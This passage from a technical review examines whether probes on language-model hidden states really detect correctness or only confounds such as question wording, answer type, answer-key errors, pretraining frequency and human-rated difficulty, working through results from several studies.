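The wording of a problem predicts failure even better. On LiveCodeBench, Lugoloobi and colleagues tested three kinds of predictor of whether at least one of five programs would pass. One used hidden states from before the answer, another the problem's length in words, and the third word counts weighted toward rare words.

| Answering model | Hidden states | Word counts | Length |
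|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The length scores are close to Di Cicco's, so nothing about length is unusual in that study. But the word counts come within 0.05 or 0.06 of the hidden states for two models and beat them for the third, so controlling for length alone does little to show whether a code probe beats a careful reading of the problem. The two Qwen models each solved only about 50 of the 341 test tasks (14% and 15%), so their AUROCs could easily be off by 0.03.

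Answer length is a separate confound from prompt length. Di Cicco stopped each answer at 1,024 tokens, and a program cut off at that point fails its tests even if the model was on its way to a correct solution. A hidden state that signals only that a long answer is coming would then predict failure. Klassert allowed 4,000 tokens, but 10% to 50% of LiveCodeBench responses, depending on the model, still contained no usable program. Some of those responses were refusals or had badly formatted code, but two of the models often used all 4,000 tokens on reasoning. Klassert excluded all the responses without a usable program, which is safer for a study of correctness.

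Results on BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks require common Python libraries, give another reason to suspect difficulty. Klassert trained the same kind of probe on it, and at the first token of the response AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.65 with the benchmark's short instructions, compared with 0.78 to 0.86 on LiveCodeBench. Klassert suspected that the prompts caused the gap, since LiveCodeBench includes sample inputs and outputs, and added such samples to BigCodeBench. The best single-token score rose for two models and fell for the other two, and none came near its LiveCodeBench score. A wide spread of difficulty in LiveCodeBench would explain the gap, but so might the difference between algorithm puzzles and library calls, and the data do not separate the two explanations.

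### Why yes-or-no questions look like known ones

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of some set of questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $g$ of guessing right:

$$P(\text{right}) = k + (1 - k)\,g$$

The chance of guessing correctly, $g$, is close to zero for an open question and about ½ for a yes-or-no question. A model that knows 40% of the answers to each type will get 40% of the open questions right and 70% of the yes-or-no questions. A probe can exploit that 30-point gap by detecting the form of the question.

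Seo and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B correctly answered 72.8% of the yes-or-no questions in Mintaka, a set of trivia questions written by crowd workers. It got 55.1% right when the question asked for an entity, such as a person or place, and 40.1% when it asked for a number. Under the formula above, 72.8% implies that the model knew only about 46% of the yes-or-no answers, so it may well have known a smaller share of these than of the entity answers. If so, a probe that scores yes-or-no questions higher would gain AUROC while wrongly ranking them as the type the model knew more about.

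(The rates need some caution. With yes-or-no and numerical questions removed, the paper gives an overall success rate of 49.7%, which is lower than the rate for every type still in the set. The figures may come from different splits.)

Guessing explains only part of the effect of answer type. Questions that ask for a number and questions that ask for a date are both open, yet their success rates differ by almost 20 points. A separate 0/1 column for each type would capture this difference, which a single yes-or-no flag would miss.

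### How an answer key creates a domain effect

Models answer questions more accurately on some subjects than on others, so a probe can gain accuracy by detecting the subject. Seo and colleagues imagine a model that does poorly on history in general but well on questions about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that has learned only to associate history questions with errors will predict errors on the Lincoln questions too.

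Domain effects can also come from the grading. ParaRel, a set of factual questions in 31 domains, includes a question about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the only accepted answer is "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that correctly replies "mathematics" is marked wrong. This problem affects many questions in the "field of work" domain but seldom occurs in domains where each question has one answer. A probe trained on these grades can learn to predict "wrong" whenever a question is about someone's field. Those predictions match the grades but don't reflect what the model knows. Another dataset, SimpleQuestions, includes a request for a TV action show, and the only accepted answer is *Genji Tsushin Agedama*. Llama 3 8B got 19% of SimpleQuestions right.

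Mintaka avoids much of this ambiguity by adding details to a question until only one answer fits. One of its questions asks for the director of *Goodfellas* who also attended New York University's film school.

A comparison of model sizes suggests that the answer key strongly affects measured accuracy on ParaRel. Llama 3 70B answered 62.2% of Mintaka questions correctly and the 8B model 55.0%, but on ParaRel the larger model scored 51.7% and the smaller 54.3%. A model with almost nine times as many parameters is unlikely to store fewer simple facts. It is more likely that many of its "errors" are true answers missing from the key.

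### Estimating the question-side effect with a small encoder

Nobody can list every shortcut of this kind, so Seo and colleagues try to measure them all together. Their Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) is the score of a predictor that sees only the question. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the questions to the large model and grade its answers.

2. Train a probe, here a small neural network with three layers of weights, to predict the grades from the large model's hidden state at the point where the answer begins.

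3. Run the text of each question through sBERT, the small text encoder mentioned earlier, and train a second network of the same design to predict the same grades from the encoder's vector. The AUROC of this network is the AQE.

4. Subtract the AQE from the probe's AUROC. The difference is the estimate of model-side information.

The method requires the encoder's vector to hold the question-side information that the large model's hidden state holds, such as domain and answer type. It also requires the encoder to store very few facts, and those facts must be unrelated to what the large model stores. It assumes that question-side and model-side contributions to AUROC are additive.

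Seo and colleagues present the subtraction as a special case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. With two contributors, a full Shapley value for model-side information $M$, given question-side information $Q$, would be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[A(M) - A(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[A(Q, M) - A(Q)\big]$$

where $A$ is the AUROC and $A(\varnothing)$ is 0.5. AQE supplies only the second bracket. The first requires the score of model-side information alone, which no one can observe because hidden states always contain both kinds. The second bracket tends to be small when the two kinds of information order many of the same pairs correctly, since the subtraction then gives all the credit for those pairs to the question.

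### When the test questions come from new domains

Seo and colleagues also dropped yes-or-no and numerical questions from Mintaka to weaken answer type as a shortcut. The encoder's AUROC fell only from 0.667 to 0.641 and the probe's from 0.771 to 0.757, so answer type explains little of either score on this dataset.

Answer type matters more in HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining two facts. Seo and colleagues removed the comparison questions, which ask for a yes or no or a choice between two named options. The encoder's score then fell to 0.554, near chance, while the probe's fell from 0.806 to 0.732, so the gap between them widened to 0.178. The paper gives the encoder's earlier score as 0.701 in one place and 0.684 in another (the second is identical to the score for a different dataset), but the gap widened in either case. Accuracy on the reduced set was nearly the same,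 at 76.3% for the probe and 76.0% for the encoder. About 71% of the answers were wrong, so predicting "wrong" every time would already be 71% accurate, which leaves little room for a better ranking to improve accuracy. Still, a developer who needed a yes-or-no decision about each answer would have gained almost nothing from the hidden states.

Seo and colleagues tested both predictors on subject domains absent from the training questions. In each cell of the table, the first number is for domains in the training questions and the second is for new ones. The differences come from the unrounded scores.

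| Dataset | Answering model | Probe | Encoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Llama 3 8B | 0.888 → 0.703 | 0.826 → 0.576 | 0.062 → 0.128 |
| ParaRel | Llama 3 70B | 0.899 → 0.687 | 0.860 → 0.533 | 0.039 → 0.154 |
| Mintaka, without yes-or-no and numerical questions | Llama 3 8B | 0.757 → 0.728 | 0.641 → 0.616 | 0.116 → 0.112 |
| Explain | Llama 3 8B | 0.847 → 0.686 | 0.694 → 0.619 | 0.153 → 0.067 |
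| Explain | Llama 3 70B | 0.837 → 0.666 | 0.677 → 0.577 | 0.160 → 0.089 |

(Several differences printed in the paper are wrong. For the original Mintaka questions it has 0.085, although 0.771 − 0.667 is 0.104. The printed value matches a subtraction of 0.686, which is an accuracy from another dataset.)

On ParaRel's familiar domains, a probe on Llama's hidden states gets an AUROC of 0.888, but a small encoder that reads only the question gets 0.826. The probe's high score is therefore not good evidence by itself that the hidden states encode what Llama knows. On new domains, both scores fall sharply and the probe's lead doubles.

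The smaller lead on familiar domains is probably an artifact of the subtraction. As in the 200-question example, a good signal adds little to a predictor that already does well, and domain predicts errors very well in ParaRel. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that model-side information becomes "more activated" once the shortcuts are weaker. This seems unlikely, at least for ParaRel, because as they describe the split, only the test questions change and the training questions stay the same, so nothing would make the probe use different information.

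The new-domain test removes the predictors' experience with the test domains, but the domains still differ in how often the model is right. An encoder score of 0.576 therefore measures how much question-side information transfers from the training domains, and the new questions may contain much more. A more direct control would be to train on all the domains and compare right and wrong answers only within the same domain. This would also remove most of the effect of incomplete answer keys, because the Bernoulli problem affects a whole domain at a time.

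The Explain dataset gives the opposite result. Seo and colleagues built it by taking names from Mintaka's entity questions, such as Simone Biles or the Battle of Gettysburg, and prompting the model to explain each one. The answers are long, and an answer with one factual mistake counts as wrong. Training on books, movies, music and sports and testing on history, geography, politics and video games lowers the probe's score by 0.161 but the encoder's by only 0.075, which removes more than half of the probe's lead.

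The smaller training set doesn't explain the drop from 0.153 to 0.067. The split discards about half of the training questions, but Mintaka loses just as large a share and its difference hardly changes, so the cause must have something to do with long answers. Perhaps the probe's lead on familiar domains came partly from question-side information that the encoder had missed, such as which kinds of film or athlete tend to produce a long answer with a mistake in it. Or the hidden states may encode knowledge of films and knowledge of battles in different directions, so that a probe trained on one doesn't work on the other. The first explanation would mean that 0.153 was always too high an estimate of model-side information, while the second would mean that 0.067 is too low. The AQE figures are not enough to tell which is right. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes on hidden states generalize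 poorly for long answers.

Seo and colleagues also tested a confidence score, which has much less room for domain information. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel's familiar domains this score was far below the probe's, at 0.692, but on new domains it was higher, at 0.731 compared with 0.703. It was also higher on Mintaka's new domains (0.755 compared with 0.728) but lower on Explain (0.623 compared with 0.686). For short facts, then, the model's output probabilities contain information about correctness that does not depend on having seen the domain before. The score can still be confounded, since confidence may be higher for famous subjects, and Seo and colleagues do not calculate an AQE for it.

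### What a small encoder misses

An encoder as small as sBERT can probably distinguish history questions from science questions, the kind of simple distinction Seo and colleagues have in mind. It may not be able to distinguish easy history questions from hard ones, a difference Llama may well encode. If Llama encodes it and sBERT does not, the subtraction counts difficulty as model-side information, and the remainder is too large.

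Seo and colleagues reply that questions within one dataset tend to be about equally complex. This is plausible for ParaRel, where the questions in a domain follow a template. It is less plausible for Mintaka, where success rates range from 40% to 73% across answer types, and it is clearly false for LiveCodeBench.

There is also some evidence that a stronger text encoder can close the gap. On the trivia questions in *No Answer Needed*, boosted trees on a much stronger text embedding beat the hidden-state probe for all six models, so the AQE subtraction would have given a negative remainder. The comparison is not quite fair to Seo and colleagues, because that probe was a simple difference of means and theirs is a neural network. But it suggests that a remainder of 0.06 or 0.12 over sBERT could shrink considerably with a stronger encoder.

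Using the largest available encoder is not an obvious improvement. A large encoder knows facts, and models trained on similar text tend to know the same ones. If it has stored who directed *Goodfellas*, then Llama probably has too, and the encoder's score will include part of what the subtraction is supposed to isolate. Seo and colleagues chose a small encoder for exactly this reason. (Some researchers have used larger models as the control anyway.)

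The AQE remainder can underestimate or overestimate model-side information, so it is neither a lower nor an upper limit. Overlap between question-side and model-side information makes it too small, which is probably the larger error on ParaRel's familiar domains. Question features that the encoder misses make it too large, and testing on new domains does not fix this if the missed feature works in every domain. One such feature would be how well known the subject is. Llama's training data contains far more about Simone Biles than about an obscure gymnast, and a probe that learned to detect fame from athletes and films could apply it to battles and presidents. The small encoder may recognize too few names to do the same.

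## Pretraining frequency

Pretraining frequency is much harder to control for than length or answer type, because researchers can't measure it from the question alone. They have to decide what to count and then search for it in trillions of words of training text. If the developer hasn't released that text, they have to estimate the count from something else.

### What to count

The footballer Pelé was born in the Brazilian city of Três Corações. For a question about his birthplace, "frequency" could mean at least four things:

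| Quantity | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Subject mentions | every reference to Pelé, under any name |
| Name mentions | references that use the name in the question, so "Pelé" but not "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" |
| Co-occurrence | passages that mention both Pelé and Três Corações |
| Fact statements | passages that say Pelé was born in Três Corações |

These counts can differ a lot. A model could train on thousands of match reports about Pelé that never mention his birthplace, and a travel guide could mention both him and the city without saying that he was born there. The model needs statements of the fact, but counting them would require software that interprets every sentence. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses co-occurrence as a stand-in and cites earlier work that found it quite accurate.

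Subject mentions are question-side information because anyone with the training text could count them using only the question. Counting co-occurrences of the subject and answer also requires knowing the correct answer, so these counts can't be used to forecast errors on new questions, though a researcher with an answer key can still control for them. Co-occurrence is also more closely tied to the fact itself, so controlling for it carries a greater risk of over-control.

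### Counting in open corpora

The simplest method is to search the pretraining text for the subject's name. This misses every passage that uses another name or a pronoun, and it includes passages about other things that share the name. For example, a search for "Buffalo" returns passages about a city, a football team and an animal.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) avoid most of these errors by counting entities instead of strings. They trained 12 small models on English Wikipedia alone (3.6 billion tokens) and labelled the entities mentioned in every passage. The labels come from Wikipedia's hyperlinks, software that matches names to entities, and software that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. Searching by these labels found more correct passages than string search for 66% to 80% of test entities, depending on the version of string search. At least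 97% of the passages it returned were about the right entity. For string search, the figure fell as low as 84% with the standard name and 27% with all known aliases and capitalization ignored. Adding aliases to find more mentions made string search worse overall.

Co-occurrence counts also depend on the size of a "passage". Developers cut long documents into pieces for training, so a model may never process the beginning and end of a document together. Merullo and colleagues counted co-occurrences only within the training sequences of OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. Their counts were about 6% lower than counts over whole documents, so counting over whole documents is probably good enough for most purposes.

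Most developers keep their training text private, so researchers usually use the number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page as a proxy for how often the text mentions the subject. Another proxy is the number of sitelinks, which is roughly the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the subject. To estimate how often the subject and the answer appear together, researchers count the Wikipedia articles that mention both. Word-frequency scores, which rate how common a word is in general text, are easy to get but describe words rather than entities, so the film *Her* would get an extremely high score because its title is a common word.

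### Which count predicts right answers

Gottesman and colleagues tested their models on PopQA, a set of questions about entities ranging from famous to obscure. The models got 7.4% of all the questions right, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. For their one-billion-parameter model, the researchers compared five predictors of accuracy: co-occurrence of the subject and answer, subject mentions, answer mentions, subject page views, and answer page views. Co-occurrence had the strongest relationship with accuracy, and it was also the best predictor for models trained on much more than Wikipedia.

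Even a perfect count would not fully determine which facts a model gets right. Between saved checkpoints, the one-billion-parameter model sometimes learned facts that had appeared fewer than ten times and forgot others that had appeared more than a thousand times. Among facts with more than a thousand co-occurrences, those it got right had more often appeared with both entities named, rather than referred to as "he" or "the city".

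Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, used sitelinks and Wikipedia co-occurrence to test larger models whose training text is not public. They calculated the partial rank correlation of each measure with accuracy, controlling for the other two. The table gives the range across six models, or three for basketball, where the other three were almost always wrong.

| Question | Co-occurrence | Subject sitelinks | Answer sitelinks |
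|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed this film? | 0.083 to 0.347 | 0.094 to 0.319 | −0.041 to −0.005 |
| Who performed this song? | 0.213 to 0.391 | 0.010 to 0.231 | −0.028 to 0.186 |
| Where was this basketball player born? | 0.073 to 0.245 | 0.000 to 0.219 | 0.175 to 0.321 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence is the dominant predictor for films and songs. This is right for songs, where co-occurrence ranks first for all six models. For films, it is barely ahead of subject sitelinks, and it is behind them for two of the six models.

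The basketball results probably have more to do with guessing. When ChatGPT got a birthplace wrong, the city it named had a median of 186 sitelinks, compared with 75 for the true birthplace, and it kept naming the same cities. A model that guesses big cities will be right about players born in them. The fame of the answer then predicts accuracy even if the model has learned nothing about the player, so a study of birthplaces needs to control for it as well.

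Ni and colleagues also counted how often the subject appears with the answer the model gave, right or wrong. Adding this count to the model's token probabilities raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.840 to 0.877. They did not test hidden states, but anyone who builds a probe to detect errors after the model answers should compare it with this count, which requires only a copy of Wikipedia.

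The name a question uses for an entity can affect whether a model answers correctly, separately from which entity it is. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked about the same facts under different names, taken from alternative titles that redirect to Wikipedia articles. Pythia-12B, an older open model, identified David Guetta as a DJ but Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, as an actor. In 23.7% of pairs in an early test on a version of PopQA, changing the name changed whether the model was right.

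They then counted subject mentions and name mentions in the training text of ten open models, using software that links names to entities. Each count, on a log scale, had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.24 with accuracy. The partial correlations show what each adds to the other:

| Name used in the question | Subject mentions, controlling for name mentions | Name mentions, controlling for subject mentions |
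|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia title | 0.102 to 0.197 | −0.084 to 0.010 |
| Alternative name | 0.065 to 0.151 | 0.033 to 0.114 |

Counting subject mentions is enough for questions that use the standard name, where also counting name mentions gains almost nothing, but questions that use nicknames or abbreviations require both counts.

These correlations are surprisingly low given the gap between 7.4% and 66% on PopQA. One likely reason is that Nishida and colleagues dropped every name that the software never found in the training text, which left 4,284 of 30,560 cases for the models trained on one of the two corpora. This removes many of the rarest names, for which frequency should matter most. Their questions also cover 16 relations, such as occupation and birthplace, and the answers are much easier to guess for some relations than for others. A control for frequency should therefore include a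 separate column for each relation.

### A medical task where frequency barely matters

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between frequency and hallucination. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. They also counted how often each concept appears in 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between that count and the rate of hallucinated codes was −0.0386, which is statistically significant (p = 0.0007) but accounts for only about 0.15% of the variance.

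This is a weak counterexample, mainly because the counts come from hospital notes rather than the training text. High blood pressure is common in hospital notes, but doctors do not normally write its catalogue code next to it. The relevant frequency is that of the concept and its code appearing together in the training text, which could be low even for very common conditions.

The study also counts only non-existent codes as hallucinations. When Opus was given the exact phrases, it gave the correct code 45% of the time, a non-existent code 14% of the time and a real but incorrect code 41% of the time. Frequency might predict the real but incorrect codes much better than the non-existent ones. At most, the result shows that frequency does not predict every kind of error, and that a count from the wrong source can be nearly useless as a control.

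### How well page views track the training text

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with counts of entity mentions in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, places, organizations, works of art and products) and kept the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most from each type. The figures are rank correlations with the number of mentions, averaged over the five types.

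| Entities | Wikipedia page views | OLMo 32B's own popularity ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 per type | 0.755 | 0.795 |
| 200 most mentioned | 0.408 | 0.509 |
| 200 least mentioned | 0.101 | 0.308 |

The study's design accounts for most of the 0.755 rank correlation that Mozafari and colleagues take as strong evidence that page views and training counts agree. The study includes only the 200 rarest and 200 most common entities, leaving out the middle 92%, where many benchmark questions probably lie. A proxy that separated these two groups but ordered the entities within each at random would still have a rank correlation of 0.75 with the true counts, because the difference between the groups makes up three quarters of the variance of the ranks from 1 to 400. Page views may therefore do little more than separate very famous entities from very obscure ones.

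The same design makes the correlations within each group too low, since each group spans only a narrow range of frequencies. If log counts and log page views were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.75 over all 5,000 entities, the expected correlation within the top or bottom 4% would be about 0.38. The correlation is 0.408 for the most-mentioned entities but far below 0.38 for the least-mentioned, so page views do seem to track counts less closely for rare entities. People are the most common subject of factual questions, and for rarely mentioned people the correlation is 0.003.

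Researchers can still use page views to sort subjects into a few broad frequency bands, but this would leave most differences in frequency among the rare subjects in the lowest band uncontrolled.

Asking OLMo which of two entities is more popular gives a ranking that tracks the counts better than page views do in all three rows. Such a ranking could serve as a proxy for models with private training text, but because it comes from the same model as the hidden states, using it as a control could remove model-side information too.

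### Do hidden states carry frequency?

Frequency can confound a probe only if the hidden states encode it. OLMo's ranking is good evidence that they do, at least when the prompt asks about popularity, because the model computes its answer from those states.

Merullo and colleagues found a more specific link. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it has to get from the hidden state for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer to a final hidden state that produces "trumpet". For some relations, one linear map approximates this step for nearly every subject:

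$$o \approx Ws + b$$

Here $s$ is the subject's hidden state and $o$ is the final hidden state. Merullo and colleagues fitted a map for each of 24 factual relations, using eight examples each. They tested each map by using it to edit the subject's hidden state and checking whether the model then gave a different answer they had chosen, such as "guitar". The success rate correlated at 0.82 with the average log co-occurrence of the relation's subjects and answers. The success rate passed 90% once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 to 2,000 times for models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, and about 4,400 times for a model with 1 billion.

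They then reversed the problem and predicted frequency from how well the maps worked. For relations left out of training, they predicted how often an answer appeared in the training text to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. They did about 30 percentage points worse when they used only the model's accuracy and the probability it gave the right answer. A predictor fitted on OLMo also worked on GPT-J, a model from another developer, with 65% of its predictions within a factor of ten. Predictions of co-occurrence were barely better than guessing the average.

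These predictions come from fitting and testing a map, though, whereas a correctness probe uses a single hidden state. They show that frequency is reflected in how a model represents facts, but not that a linear probe can detect frequency at the last prompt token. An easy direct test would be to train a linear regression to predict the log of subject mentions from the same hidden states that the correctness probe uses.

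### Probe results by type of error

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with page views directly. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and divided the errors into two types. An associated hallucination reflects a real association with the subject, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he lived for many years. An unassociated hallucination has little connection to the subject, such as naming a plausible city for someone the model has no information about.

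The researchers distinguished associated from unassociated hallucinations by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its predictions changed. They counted an error as associated if the predictions changed more than they did for the average correct answer. Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The mix depends heavily on how famous the person is:

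| Wikipedia page views | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bin | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest bin | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated hallucinations make up about 1% of the errors in the lowest bin and 29% of those in the highest. In one late layer, their hidden states overlap almost completely with those of correct answers, while the hidden states of unassociated hallucinations form a clearly separate cluster. After being trained to refuse when it would give an unassociated hallucination, Llama refused 82% of the questions that had led to one. It refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated hallucinations, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly.

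Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes to distinguish each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Predictor | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views alone | 0.87 | 0.48 |

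(The last-token probe does about the same on Mistral, with 0.92 and 0.63. The paper gives two different sets of figures for page views on Mistral, 0.84 and 0.52 in one table and 0.81 and 0.57 in another.)

Page views predict unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes do, without any access to the model. Because AUROC is an average over pairs, weighting the two page-view figures by the number of errors of each type gives the figure for all of Llama's errors, about 0.81. Many published probes do no better on trivia. A high score on questions about a mix of famous and obscure people is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything other than fame.

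The results for associated hallucinations are more encouraging for probes. Page views are useless for predicting these errors, at 0.48, but the last-token probe reaches 0.69. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a comparison at equal frequency. It suggests that the hidden states contain some information about correctness beyond how famous the subject is.

The probe could have reached 0.69 partly by detecting something other than whether the answers were true. First, it could have detected how much the model relied on the subject's name. By definition, every associated hallucination depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, while the correct answers fall on both sides of that average. A probe that detected only this reliance could therefore separate some correct answers from associated hallucinations. Defining the groups this way also makes unassociated hallucinations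 easier to detect, since they all depend on the name less than the average correct answer does. Second, the probe could have used the relation. If Llama's associated hallucinations are more often about spouses than birth dates, for example, detecting the relation would be enough to score above chance.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. This fits their results well, although 0.69 is compatible with a weak signal of truth. Their conclusion also makes any control for frequency harder to interpret. If the frequency bins are the same size, the highest has about five times as many right-wrong pairs as the lowest, because almost every answer in the lowest bin is wrong. Comparing right and wrong answers within bins would therefore give most of the weight to famous people, whose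 errors are more often associated and harder to detect. A probe's AUROC could fall because the control has removed a confounding shortcut, but also because the remaining comparisons are harder, which is not confounding.

### What a controlled study would need

None of these studies regresses frequency out of a correctness probe, or compares right and wrong answers about equally frequent subjects. Cheang and colleagues test page views as an alternative to the probe, and Ni and colleagues add co-occurrence to token probabilities, but neither group combines a frequency measure with hidden states. How much of a probe's accuracy would remain after controlling for frequency is still unknown.

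The model's training text would have to be public. OLMo 3 is a good candidate because Mozafari and colleagues have already indexed its corpus. The LMEnt models have better counts, but they get so few questions right that a study would struggle to find enough correct answers. Even with a stronger model, studying rare subjects requires many questions. At the 5% success rate in Cheang and colleagues' lowest bin, finding 500 correct answers takes 10,000 questions.

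The researcher would use entity-linking software to count subject mentions and co-occurrences. Subjects with a count of zero should stay in the data, marked in a separate column, because dropping them removes the cases where frequency matters most. The baseline would then predict correctness from a flexible curve in log subject mentions and a column for each relation. The researcher would report how much the probe adds to this baseline and the probe's AUROC within narrow bands of subject mentions.

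A second version would add co-occurrence to the baseline. If the probe improves on the baseline only in the first version, it may be detecting only how much the training text says about the fact, which is hard to separate from whether the model has stored it. Publishing both versions would let readers judge. The study should also report the two types of hallucination separately, so that a change in the mix of errors is not mistaken for the effect of removing a confound.

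The alternative names collected by Nishida and colleagues allow an even tighter comparison. When a model answers correctly under one name and incorrectly under another, the two cases have the same fact, subject mentions and co-occurrence, so we can test whether the probe gives the correct case a higher score. The early test with Pythia-12B had about 3,400 such pairs.

Name mentions still differ, however. In 82% of those pairs the model was right under the Wikipedia title and wrong under the alternative, so a probe that simply scored familiar names higher would appear to predict errors very well. The most informative pairs are those in which the model was right only under the rarer name. If the probe scores that name higher, none of the frequency counts can explain the result, although a clue in the name itself, such as a surname that suggests a country, still could.

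## Human-rated difficulty

Pretraining frequency matters most when a question asks for a stored fact. In mathematics and programming, where the model has to work out the answer, the main alternative explanation for a probe's success is that it detects how hard people find the problem. As noted earlier, LiveCodeBench's three difficulty tiers alone seemed to predict failure with an AUROC of about 0.77. A good control needs a difficulty score for each question, and the available scores do not all measure the same thing.

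### Where difficulty scores come from

The simplest difficulty score is the share of test-takers who get a question wrong. Exams with many test-takers can measure this precisely. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions from the US medical licensing exam that more than 300 medical students had each answered. But an error rate depends on who took the test. If half the entrants to an open school contest miss one problem and half the finalists in an elite tournament miss another, the error rates are identical even though the second problem is much harder.

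Item response theory gets around this by estimating the ability of the people together with the difficulty of the questions. In the one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, a person with ability $\theta$ solves a question of difficulty $\beta$ with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A person with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. In the contest example, if all the school entrants have ability 0 and all the finalists have ability 2, the problem that half the entrants missed has difficulty 0 and the problem that half the finalists missed has difficulty 2. Allowing for guesses raises the 27% to about 42% on a multiple-choice question with five options.

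*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used this theory to score the difficulty of 3,975 problems from American mathematics contests, from the middle-school AMC 8 to the much harder HMMT tournament. The scores run from 0 to 1. A problem about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes gets 0.134, and one about how many distinct integers can appear in a 16 × 16 table gets 0.784.

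The contests publish only the percentage of students who solved each problem, not each student's answers. This makes difficulty harder to compare across contests, because the formula depends only on $\theta - \beta$, a student's ability minus a problem's difficulty. Adding 1 to the ability of everyone in a contest and to the difficulty of all its problems leaves the predicted percentages unchanged. Unless two contests share students or problems, the gap between their difficulty scores depends on what the researchers assume about the entrants' ability.

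Experts can also grade questions without testing anyone. The usual sources compare as follows:

| Source | Example | What it measures | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Korea's college entrance exam | share who got it wrong | the students who took that paper |
| Item response theory | American mathematics contests | difficulty, adjusted for ability | students who enter contests |
| Expert rating | GPQA, graduate-level science (two experts, 4-point scale) | how hard an expert judges it | whoever the expert has in mind |
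| Exam points | Korea's exam (2, 3 or 4 points) | how demanding the setters meant it to be | the students they expected |
| Benchmark tier | MATH, competition problems (levels 1 to 5) | a coarse grade | depends on where the tiers came from |

Some "difficulty" scores do not come from people. Easy2Hard-Bench's scores for GSM8K use the same 0-to-1 format, but Ding and colleagues computed them from the results of thousands of language models.

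### Hidden states encode difficulty for students

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes to predict these scores from the hidden states of 60 open models. On the contest problems, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty for students. On GSM8K, where the scores come from language models, the best correlation was 0.58. They conclude that models encode human difficulty much better than difficulty for models.

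The two datasets in that comparison also differ in their range of difficulty. The contest problems range from middle-school exercises to tournament finals, while GSM8K contains only grade-school word problems, and a narrow range lowers a correlation. The result for small models is more informative. Models with only half a billion parameters still reached correlations of 0.82 to 0.84, though they can presumably solve few of the contest problems. So a model can encode how hard students find a problem without being able to solve it, as one would expect of question-side information.

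In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with difficulty levels from DeepMath, another mathematics dataset. Their linear probe for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted an average difficulty of 2.7 for level 3 problems and 9.6 for level 9 problems.

Lugoloobi and Russell also trained a small Qwen model on mathematics by reinforcement learning and fitted new probes after every step. After regressing the step number out of both probe quality and the model's test accuracy, they found that the probe for human difficulty tended to do better when the model was more accurate, while the probe for the GSM8K scores tended to do worse. Both relationships were statistically significant, but they come from a single training run, and the significance tests overstate the evidence because successive versions of the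 model are so similar.

### Two kinds of difficulty on the same problems

Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted both kinds of difficulty on the same contest problems to avoid comparing different datasets. The targets were Easy2Hard-Bench's difficulty score for students and the answering model's success rate. They measured the success rate over 50 attempts per problem for two Qwen models and five for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. The table gives rank correlations on the test problems. "Word counts" is the same TF-IDF baseline as for LiveCodeBench.

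| Target and predictor | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | GPT-OSS, low effort | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: hidden states | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
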